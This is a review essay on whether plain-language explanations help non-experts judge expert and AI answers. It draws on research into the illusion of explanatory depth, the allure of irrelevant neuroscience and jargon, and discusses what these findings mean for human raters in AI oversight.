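# Does putting expert explanations into plain language help or mislead non-expert evaluators?

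## The problem of judging an explanation one could not have produced

People often have to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. A patient weighs a surgeon's advice without having studied surgery, and many people now do the same with what AI systems tell them about their health or taxes. One proposed aid is the plain-language explanation, which gives the reasons for an answer in everyday words and defines any jargon it keeps. It is still unclear how much such explanations improve people's judgments and how much they only make people more confident and easier to persuade.

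According to The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), the AI-written summaries above Google's search results advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Search Engine Journal reported that Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". Google disputed the investigation and said many of its examples were based on incomplete screenshots.

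Suppose a patient's brother, who has no medical training, reads this advice and asks the system for its reasons. The system might give a technical explanation: "The tumour obstructs the pancreatic duct and causes exocrine insufficiency. With lipase activity low, dietary triglycerides pass through unhydrolysed and produce steatorrhoea, so the patient should restrict fat." Or it might give a plain one: "The pancreas makes the juices that break down fat. The tumour blocks them, so fatty food goes through undigested and upsets the gut. The patient should therefore eat low-fat food."

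The brother can understand almost none of the first version. He can follow the second from start to finish, and it agrees with what everyone has heard about fatty food. Its physiology is also right. The blocked duct and the undigested fat are real, and *Pancreatic exocrine insufficiency* (de la Iglesia, Vujasinovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 to 90 percent of pancreatic cancer patients have this enzyme shortage. But the advice is wrong, because both versions leave out that patients can take the missing enzymes by mouth. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* lists no foods to avoid because of the disease, advises people who have lost weight against low-fat products, and recommends more enzymes with a fattier meal. The bad advice can still appear to work. De la Iglesia and colleagues note that patients who cut down on fat may have no symptoms, and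 that malnutrition often sets in before the telltale stools appear.

The brother's ignorance is not unusual. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay understanding of how things work as coarse and full of gaps, and argues that scientists are not so different. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the raw signal becomes a result. A biologist who studies how cells move relies on specialists in other fields, who rely on others in turn. Science still works because scientists have a good sense of whom to ask and when they don't need to ask. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, similarly argue that because lay readers seldom know enough to check a scientific claim directly, they usually do best to find the right expert and rely on that person's judgment.

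A novice evaluator has to judge an answer without the knowledge to work it out alone. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, explains that lay users have few independent grounds for checking a medical recommendation, so they are easier to sway and less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Why AI developers depend on novice evaluators

Developers use human approval to train AI models as well as to check their work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists RLHF among common current training methods, along with a variant in which other models supply the ratings. RLHF assumes that raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)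 raises the worry of what happens once outputs exceed human understanding. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed several procedures for it, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

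In medicine, chatbots already perform much better alone than people do when using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and assigned most of them a chatbot to consult. When given the full scenarios directly, the three models, all from 2024, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or used what they knew. Part of the gap came from poor communication, since users often left symptoms out, but part of it looks like poor judgment. Of the conditions the models suggested in conversation, 34.0 percent were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7 percent.

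### Two expectations about plain words

Plain words might help readers spot bad reasoning. A reader without medical training can do little with the phrase "lipase activity", but once told that the patient cannot digest fat, may ask whether the missing digestive juices come in a pill, or whether someone who is losing weight should be giving up the richest foods. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), which works out conditions under which a person with limited time and knowledge could check a model's claims, cites psychological work suggesting that people are better at evaluating arguments put to them than at scrutinising their own.

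Non-experts can judge explanations fairly well when the subject is familiar. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people short chatbot exchanges about complaints such as heartburn, rashes and fever in a child. Averaged over the scenarios, about 75 percent of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and about 23 percent agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. The two researchers decided which advice counted as accurate without a clinician. Most adults also know something about these complaints, unlike a subject such as pancreatic enzymes.

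The opposite expectation is that hard words help by reminding the brother that he doesn't know enough to judge the explanation and should call the nurse. Plain language removes that reminder but leaves the topic as complicated as before. Scharrer and colleagues point out that understanding information does not equip readers to judge whether it is true. They call readers' tendency to forget this when a text is easy the easiness effect.

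Whether plain language helps probably depends on where the mistake is. It can make a bad step in an explanation easier to notice. But if the stated facts are sound and the mistake is an omission, as with the enzymes, readers have to think of the missing fact themselves, and a smooth explanation gives them little reason to look for it. AI systems add a further problem because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A reader who checks the explanation and finds no fault may therefore not have checked the process that produced the answer.

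### What the studies measure

Research on explanations reports several different outcomes, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Comprehension is whether the reader understands what the text says. Researchers either ask readers to rate their own understanding or test them with questions. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) tested explanations of a computer-security technology on non-experts. They were more likely to answer correctly when the text stated the answer than when they had to infer it. A good score on questions whose answers are stated in the text may show little more than attentive reading.

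Satisfaction covers whether readers find an explanation clear and trustworthy, and whether they would want another like it. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), ten people rated simplified answers about diabetes. Those without a medical background rated the answers 4.78 out of 5 for ease and 4.02 for trustworthiness, and in 45 of 49 ratings the participant said they would use the tool again. These figures don't measure whether the ten would have noticed a wrong answer.

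Acceptance and discrimination describe an evaluator's verdicts. The acceptance rate is the share of answers the evaluator judges correct, whether or not they are. Discrimination is how well the evaluator tells correct answers from incorrect ones.

High comprehension and satisfaction can go along with poor discrimination. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians grade AI answers to patients' questions as high or low in accuracy, and then showed lay readers a selection of them mixed with doctors' answers. The readers rated their understanding of the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.56 out of 5, against 4.32 for the doctors' answers. They also found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and were inclined to follow them. (Simpler wording is not an obvious culprit, since a standard readability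 formula showed no significant difference.)

How much people like an explanation also doesn't predict how much it helps them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs with the help of a simulated AI. Participants preferred and trusted the explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they were better at catching its errors when the explanation showed them similar plates of food instead.

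Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, needs a separate measure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants how likely each AI answer was to be correct, then computed the area under the curve. This is the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had usable information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

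Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often the person is right. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by grouping the ratings into confidence bands, taking the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were correct, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bands that held more ratings. A person can score perfectly on either calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. If half of a set of answers are right, someone who rates every answer at 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones. Someone who gives every right answer 95 percent and every wrong one 90 percent discriminates perfectly but is far too confident about the wrong ones.

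The remaining outcome is willingness to defer. Scharrer and colleagues ask readers how far they agree with a claim, how far they trust their own judgment of it, and, separately, whether they would like to consult an expert. Denecke and Gabarron also ask whether people would seek a second opinion. The brother cannot tell good dietary advice from bad, but this does no harm as long as he rings the nurse. An explanation that stops him ringing can hurt the patient even if it doesn't change his ability to tell good advice from bad.

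### One hundred answers

Acceptance and discrimination need to be counted separately. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 AI answers, 50 of them right. The reviewer judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Acceptance rate | Correct judgments (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 25 | 55% | 55 |
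| Explanation A | 40 | 35 | 75% | 55 |
| Explanation B | 40 | 20 | 60% | 70 |

Explanation A persuades the reviewer to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, which leaves the reviewer exactly as reliable as before. Explanation B informs the reviewer, who accepts the same ten additional right answers but rejects five more of the wrong ones. A study that recorded only whether people accepted right answers could not distinguish A from B, and one that recorded only overall acceptance would rank A first. A training process that rewarded a model for each approval would also favor A, which gets 75 approvals to B's 60.

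Even the number of correct judgments misleads when most of the answers are right. Suppose the reviewer accepts the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, but 90 of the 100 answers are right. Correct judgments then rise from 59 with no explanation to 75 with A and 78 with B. A looks almost as good as B, although it only makes the reviewer accept more answers from a system that is usually right. That is a gain in practice, but telling the reviewer that the system is right nine times in ten could achieve as much. Reporting separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues set a separate limit on each kind of error for this sort of review. Checkability is defined by the same two requirements, that a less capable verifier accepts a system's correct answers and cannot be persuaded to accept wrong ones.

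### Three changes that pass for plain language

A writer who puts a text into plain language may replace its technical terms, shorten it, or leave out some of its content. *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for chronic pancreatitis 2021* is a useful example of a text that could be rewritten this way. Chronic pancreatitis is a lasting inflammation of the pancreas that can lead to the same enzyme shortage as pancreatic cancer. For patients in the "decompensated stage with pancreatic exocrine insufficiency," the guideline recommends 40 to 70 grams of fat a day, or 30 to 40 percent of total calories, together with enzyme replacement.

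Replacing the terms gives "once the pancreas no longer delivers enough digestive juice", and careful substitution like this can keep everything a patient would act on. Shortening might mean giving the fat allowance in grams and dropping the equivalent share of calories, which would leave the instruction usable. Leaving out content gives something like "people with chronic pancreatitis should keep eating fat". This version is the easiest to read, but it omits the enzymes and the stage of the disease. It is wrong for patients at an earlier stage who are in pain, because the same guideline recommends a short-term low-fat diet for them.

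Scharrer and colleagues observe that science journalists routinely swap terms and omit complex details, so an experimenter who compares a journal article with a newspaper report of it changes both at once. Length also has an effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The brevity of a short plain text may therefore offset some of the persuasiveness it gains from being easy to read. An experiment could find no difference between the two texts because two real effects cancelled out, and if it did find a difference, it would not show which change had caused it.

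## Experiments on people who overrate their own understanding

People who easily follow an explanation tend to feel that they understand the subject. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes this feeling from understanding itself, which is an ability. Someone who understands a lock can predict what it will do, repair it when it jams, and say what would happen if a part were missing. The feeling is useful because it tells people when they know enough to stop looking, but it is unreliable. If the plain account of the blocked pancreas makes the patient's brother feel that he understands, he may stop looking before he learns about the enzymes.

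Psychologists have studied one version of this mistake, the illusion of explanatory depth, since 2002. It is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) ran the experiments that gave the illusion its name. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with samples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they re-rated their original knowledge after each of these stages.

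The ratings fell, and participants were often shocked at how little they knew. Someone who has used a zipper thousands of times may start with a rating of five, then find they can't write down what the slider does to the teeth. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation from two of the original studies that puts the drop at about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

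Rozenblit and Keil found much less overestimation when they asked about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. This is their main reason for treating the illusion as more specific than general overconfidence. The difference makes intuitive sense, because someone trying to recall the capital of Mongolia can tell whether a name comes to mind, but someone thinking about a zipper can mistake a vague picture of interlocking teeth for an explanation. The illusion may extend further than Rozenblit and Keil found, however. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found it for familiar film plots, though again not for common procedures.

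### Proposed causes

Ylikoski summarises four reasons Rozenblit and Keil suggested for why people overrate their understanding. First, people confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone holding a can opener can work out much of how it works by looking, and then believes they already knew it. Second, people confuse levels of explanation. Understanding what a car's brakes are for may make someone feel that they also know how the brake lines and pads work. Third, explanations have no obvious end point, so it is hard to test oneself against a complete one. Fourth, people seldom have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

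The confusion of levels and the missing end point both matter to someone reading a plain-language explanation. When the brother reads that "the pancreas makes the juices that break down fat," he learns what the organ is for, and he may mistake that small insight for knowledge of the underlying digestion and treatment. He also doesn't know what a complete explanation would contain, so he can't notice that one part is missing.

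Everyday language encourages the confusion between use and mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. People may therefore answer a question about mechanism as if it were about use. They rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about mechanism.

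These causes don't explain why people overrate themselves on some subjects more than others. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday topics, such as how WiFi works. In their own experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Neither social pressure to know about an event nor a distracting memory task directly changed how much the students overrated their understanding, although an exploratory analysis found that students who did badly on the memory task overrated theirs more.

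### Children, mental disorders and the difference between explaining and listing

Mills and Keil (2004) found the illusion in children as well as adults. It also appears in subjects that people know to be poorly understood. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked about 50 people to rate their understanding of devices and then explain them, and about 50 others to do the same for mental disorders, with questions such as how the symptoms of depression develop. Ratings dropped in both groups, but less for the disorders. Ratings for the disorders had started lower, and the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly after they gave their explanations.

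Zeveney and Marsh suggest that people partly mistake what others know for what they know themselves, and that they do this less when a field seems poorly understood or when experts seem to hold most of the knowledge. If so, jargon may reduce readers' overconfidence partly by signaling that a subject belongs to experts, though the researchers didn't test this by varying the wording.

Their second experiment tested whether people have to explain something to realize they overrate their understanding of it, or whether thinking hard about it is enough. A hundred people rated their understanding of eight disorders. Half then tried to explain each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31. The other half listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could, and their average rating barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02.

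*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reports the same contrast in politics. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their attitudes became more moderate. People who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy showed neither change. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) failed to reproduce the effect on attitudes in three preregistered attempts.

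A review procedure has a better chance of reducing evaluators' false confidence if it asks them to explain how an answer works, including how each step leads to the next. Asking them to list reasons for accepting the answer will probably do little.

### Whether explaining reveals a particular gap

The usual account is that trying to explain how a zipper works shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If so, it should not change how well they think they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again.

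The first experiment used six mechanical devices and had no comparison group. The second added a comparison group who typed out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. It also defined "understanding" as being able to give the whole causal chain, in case participants had changed their minds between ratings about what the word meant. The third experiment kept the zipper and the speedometer but replaced the other devices with snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. The average ratings before and after were as follows.

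| | The thing explained | The five other things | All six, for people who copied a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 3.99 to 3.60 | 3.99 to 3.45 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 3.47 to 3.11 | 3.47 to 3.03 | 3.56 to 3.37 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 4.07 to 3.86 | 4.01 to 3.59 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

On average, people's ratings of things they had not explained fell at least as much as their ratings of the thing they had explained. Meyers and colleagues warn against reading much into the larger drop for unexplained things, because the pattern differed from item to item. Copying out the bedroom text also lowered ratings, so some of the drop comes from answering the same question twice, and earlier studies without such a comparison may have overstated the effect of explaining. Explaining lowered ratings more than copying did, but for the explained thing the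 difference was only 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third.

In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of it slightly higher afterward but lowered their ratings of everything else. The same happened with snow. This result doesn't fit well with the usual account, and it makes it less likely that participants lowered all their ratings just to give the experimenters what they seemed to want. However, more people seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups than the copying groups, so the people who remained in the explaining groups may have been more reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that dropout was more uneven in the third experiment than in the second, but the effects were smaller.

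Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, got a similar result with a procedure closer to the original. Seventy-four students rated their understanding of twelve household devices. They then explained six of the devices, re-rating each one straight afterwards, before re-rating the other six. Ratings fell for both sets, and fell further for the devices the students had not explained. But those devices always came last, after the students had struggled through six explanations, so the order may account for part of the difference.

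The usual account still holds in part. In an earlier experiment, Wilson and Marsh (2023) found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding more when they thought their explanation was incomplete, and when it contained fewer causal links. In the 2024 experiment, the quality of the explanations again affected ratings for the devices people had explained, but not for the others. The Waterloo thesis, which used ChatGPT to grade participants' explanations, reported similar results. The more people had overestimated how well they could explain something, the more their rating for it fell, but this didn't carry over to their ratings for other things.

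The thesis concludes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. This is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, though some results don't fit. According to Meyers and colleagues, an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson (2015) found that explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do well, could also lower people's ratings of their understanding of other things. But when the thesis mixed common procedures in with the devices, the illusion disappeared. It is also unclear how long the general drop lasts, though Meyers and colleagues suspect that it is short-lived.

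### Explanations from chatbots, search engines and videos

The participants in these experiments relied on what they already knew, whereas a novice evaluator usually has someone else's explanation to read. A few studies have looked at how reading an explanation affects people's sense that they understand.

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. ChatGPT had written a detailed explanation for each question beforehand. One group of students asked a customised ChatGPT the questions, and it returned the prepared texts. A second group read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group got nothing to read. The students then rated on a seven-point scale how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it.

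The chatbot group's ratings fell the most between prediction and result. They fell 0.54 points more than the ratings of students who had read the same texts, and 0.90 points more than those of students who had read nothing. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the students who had read the same texts. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the chatbot group's explanations were less accurate.

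Both groups saw the same words, so the wording can't explain the difference. Students may read less carefully when a chatbot gives them an answer, or they may partly count the chatbot's knowledge as their own. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the second group neither asked a chatbot nor knew that one had written the texts. A larger drop can also come from either a higher prediction or a poorer explanation afterwards, and the chatbot group did write poorer explanations.

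Comparing the students who simply read the texts with those who read nothing is a better test of whether an explanation inflates confidence at all. The readers' ratings appear to have fallen about 0.36 points further, a figure obtained by subtracting one reported difference from the other. Each reported difference has a standard error of 0.25, so this gap could easily be chance.

Experiments on internet search give clearer evidence of unearned confidence than the chatbot experiment does. Zeveney and Marsh describe experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) in which people searched the internet for explanations of some topics and then judged how well they could explain others. Searching made them more confident about the other topics, although they had not looked any of those up. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people had confused knowledge that exists in the world with their own knowledge.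 The students in the chatbot experiment rated themselves on the questions they had just read about, so some of their confidence may have been deserved. However, the chatbot experiment had the advantage of collecting the students' explanations, and it showed that they were worse.

Searching for information on one topic makes people more confident that they understand other topics, and they lose some of that confidence after failing to explain something unrelated. How well people feel they understand a topic seems to depend a good deal on whether they have just felt knowledgeable or ignorant, even about something else. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to get, partly because people may trust a source's authority and mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

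Teaching videos can also make students overrate their understanding. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, compared physics students who only watched an explanatory video with others who also had to apply its content to new situations. The tasks reduced the illusion by about 0.69 standard deviations immediately afterwards. A second study compared these demanding tasks with simple ones that only required students to remember the video, and both kinds worked about equally well over the longer term. Students who knew less physics at the start were more prone to the illusion, which suggests that novice evaluators may be too.

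### Humbler evaluators and better judgments

Rating your own understanding is different from judging whether an answer is right, and the experiments on devices and chatbots never gave people a wrong answer to catch. The work on physics videos comes closer, because Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's definition of an illusion of understanding includes being sure you have understood an explanation that is itself wrong. They cite *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2023) as evidence that videos teaching common misconceptions can leave learners feeling that they understand the topic well. In a narrow sense these learners are correct, since they have understood what the video told them, and the same is true of the brother and the advice about fat.

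Asking the evaluator to repeat the explanation in his own words might not help much. He could describe how each step leads to the next, from the blocked juices to the low-fat diet, and reasonably be pleased with his answer. He needs a question that goes beyond the text, such as what would happen if the patient could get the juices some other way. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's demanding tasks were of this kind, but an evaluator must either know enough to think of such a question or get it from someone else.

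Explaining lowers confidence across the board, which further limits its value. Suppose that struggling to explain a zipper makes a reviewer ten percentage points less sure of every AI answer. The reviewer will accept fewer answers and, if overconfident before, will be better calibrated. But the answers' ranking by confidence stays the same, so discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, doesn't change. Discrimination would improve only if explaining lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Explaining the answer itself might do this when the answer is wrong because its mechanism makes no sense, and the reviewer gets stuck at the bad step.

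A general loss of confidence could still be useful if it led people to consult an expert. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, participants read what either professional economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. People who had first failed to explain something moved further towards the economists' view than towards the same view from the public. The effect was the same whether they had failed to explain the issue itself or how a helicopter takes off. The brother might therefore ring the nurse, but he might just as easily defer to the AI system if that is the expert in front of him.

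Hardly any of this research varies how plainly an explanation is written. The closest finding, from Alter and colleagues (2010) as cited by Meyers and colleagues, is that people may rate their understanding of an object higher when they think about it abstractly, because the gaps are harder to see. This suggests that a plain explanation might make readers more aware of what they don't know if it replaces technical terms with concrete parts and steps, but would hide those gaps if it is simple because it is vague.

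## Experiments on explanations that sound technical

Other experiments do vary the wording, usually by adding technical language that explains nothing. If such language makes readers like an explanation better, plain wording might help them just by removing that language.

In the best known of these experiments, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people find it hard to take the viewpoint of someone who knows less. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which is circular because it only restates the finding. Each explanation also came in a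 version with an added remark that brain scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. The remark improves neither explanation, because knowing where in the brain a mistake happens does not explain why people make it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Novices, students and experts all rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices and the 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, but not to the 48 neuroscience experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was included. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, add that the neuroscience appealed to the students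 even more than to the novices. A little training in a field may not stop people from being swayed by its vocabulary, although 22 students are too few to be sure.

### Length, brain pictures and relevance

The explanations with neuroscience were longer than those without, so people may have preferred them only for their length. Weisberg and colleagues tested this by padding some of the explanations without neuroscience and shortening some of those with it, so that each kind came in a long and a short version. More than 300 students and online workers rated the explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated long explanations 0.22 points higher than short ones and, independently of length, rated explanations with neuroscience 0.23 points higher than those without. Both effects were much smaller than the 0.71-point difference between good and bad explanations.

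Irrelevant neuroscience in the text seems to make explanations more appealing with or without a brain image. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that a brain image made the reasoning in a science article seem better, but Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed later attempts to reproduce this and found little support for it. One series of attempts had nearly 2,000 participants, and when the researchers combined their results with the original data, the effect was close to zero. Weisberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience in the text made explanations more appealing, but adding a brain image made no further difference.

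The added neuroscience may also have been less irrelevant than the researchers assumed. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society about a similar experiment with popular articles on education, argued that the brain findings came from real studies and gave the claims some support. He wanted a test with nonsensical claims. His objection is weaker against the 2008 study, because the experts there thought the neuroscience made good explanations worse.

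Weisberg and colleagues came closest to measuring how well people tell good explanations from bad ones. They showed about 260 people a good and a bad explanation side by side, and participants chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equal. Someone guessing at random among these three answers would pick the good explanation a third of the time.

| Explanations that contained neuroscience | Trials on which people chose the good explanation |
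|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

One participant liked an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". The drop in the last row came mainly from the university students. The online workers did not do significantly worse when only the bad explanation had neuroscience than when neither did. People chose well when both explanations contained neuroscience, so the problem seems to arise when only one has the more appealing style. Someone comparing two answers may therefore benefit from seeing both in the same style, whether technical or plain.

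Another of their experiments suggests that replacing technical terms may not be enough. About 170 people rated explanations that referred to the brain either in simple terms, such as "brain scans" and "visual area", or in technical ones, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both versions averaged about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations that didn't mention the brain, which participants in the earlier experiment on length had rated. Changing "parietal lobe" to "part of the brain" would have left the appeal intact, and a writer would have had to cut the remark to remove it.

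### How large the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled the results of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. They found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect, which varied a good deal between experiments. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, and when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience.

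The effect was also stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. These measures came from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of this. Still, irrelevant neuroscience seems to strengthen people's feeling that something has been explained to them more than it changes what they conclude.

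Väth and colleagues' own results are mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. They liked the good explanation better without the neuroscience (0.83) than with it (0.28), and rated the bad explanation near zero in both versions. The results differed so much between years that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

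The team then tested all 18 findings from the 2008 study online with 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike in 2008, it did not raise the ratings of bad explanations significantly more than those of good ones. Good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones explained nothing. People with more expertise were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad. Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment on only a few topics could easily give misleading results.

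Most of this work concerns psychology, as Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor pointed out about the early studies, and people might be unusually willing to believe that brain science improves on psychology. But Väth and colleagues describe later research by Hopkins's team in which people also favoured explanations in several other sciences that contained irrelevant information from a more basic science.

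### Crushed candy and colliding leptons

Jargon can also make readers more resistant to persuasion. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 people read about emerging technologies, and found that jargon had this effect by making the information harder to process.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out when jargon helps and when it hurts. They noticed that earlier studies in which people liked jargon had mostly used poor explanations, added jargon to the existing text, and asked how satisfying the result was. Studies in which people disliked jargon had used fairly complete explanations, replaced plain words with jargon, and asked how comprehensible the result was. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore varied all three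 factors in the same series of experiments.

Their first three experiments covered crystals that form in wine, candy that gives off light when crushed, and scented candles as a cause of bladder cancer. Each experiment had more than 700 participants. For the candy, the plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". One version kept most of this wording but added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Another replaced the plain words with jargon and stayed about the same length: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

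The complete explanation supplied the missing steps: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and the energy from its discharges re-emerges as visible light. A "minimal" explanation gave only part of the mechanism. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The table shows how far jargon changed their ratings, compared with the plain version of the same explanation.

| | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
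|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular explanations | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal explanations | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete explanations | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from zero. Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. Length cannot fully explain this, because satisfaction also rose when jargon replaced plain words and the word count stayed about the same. In that version, people liked the circular explanations more even though they found them harder to understand.

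### Why people accept words they don't understand

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice a gap in an explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" assumes that this phrase names the link between the two. A complete explanation has no such gap, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

To test this, 1,014 people were asked how much explanations of five topics had gaps, meaning that they lacked information a complete explanation would need. Adding jargon to circular explanations made people see fewer gaps and raised their satisfaction by 0.80 points. With complete explanations, jargon had a weaker effect on perceived gaps and no clear effect on satisfaction. The difference in perceived gaps statistically accounted for more than half of jargon's effect on satisfaction with circular explanations.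 On its own, this is weak evidence that seeing fewer gaps made people more satisfied, because they gave both ratings on the same page, and anyone who liked an explanation for another reason might also have reported fewer gaps.

Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but not complete ones. The writer's perceived expertise can't easily explain this difference, because jargon made writers seem more expert to participants in both cases.

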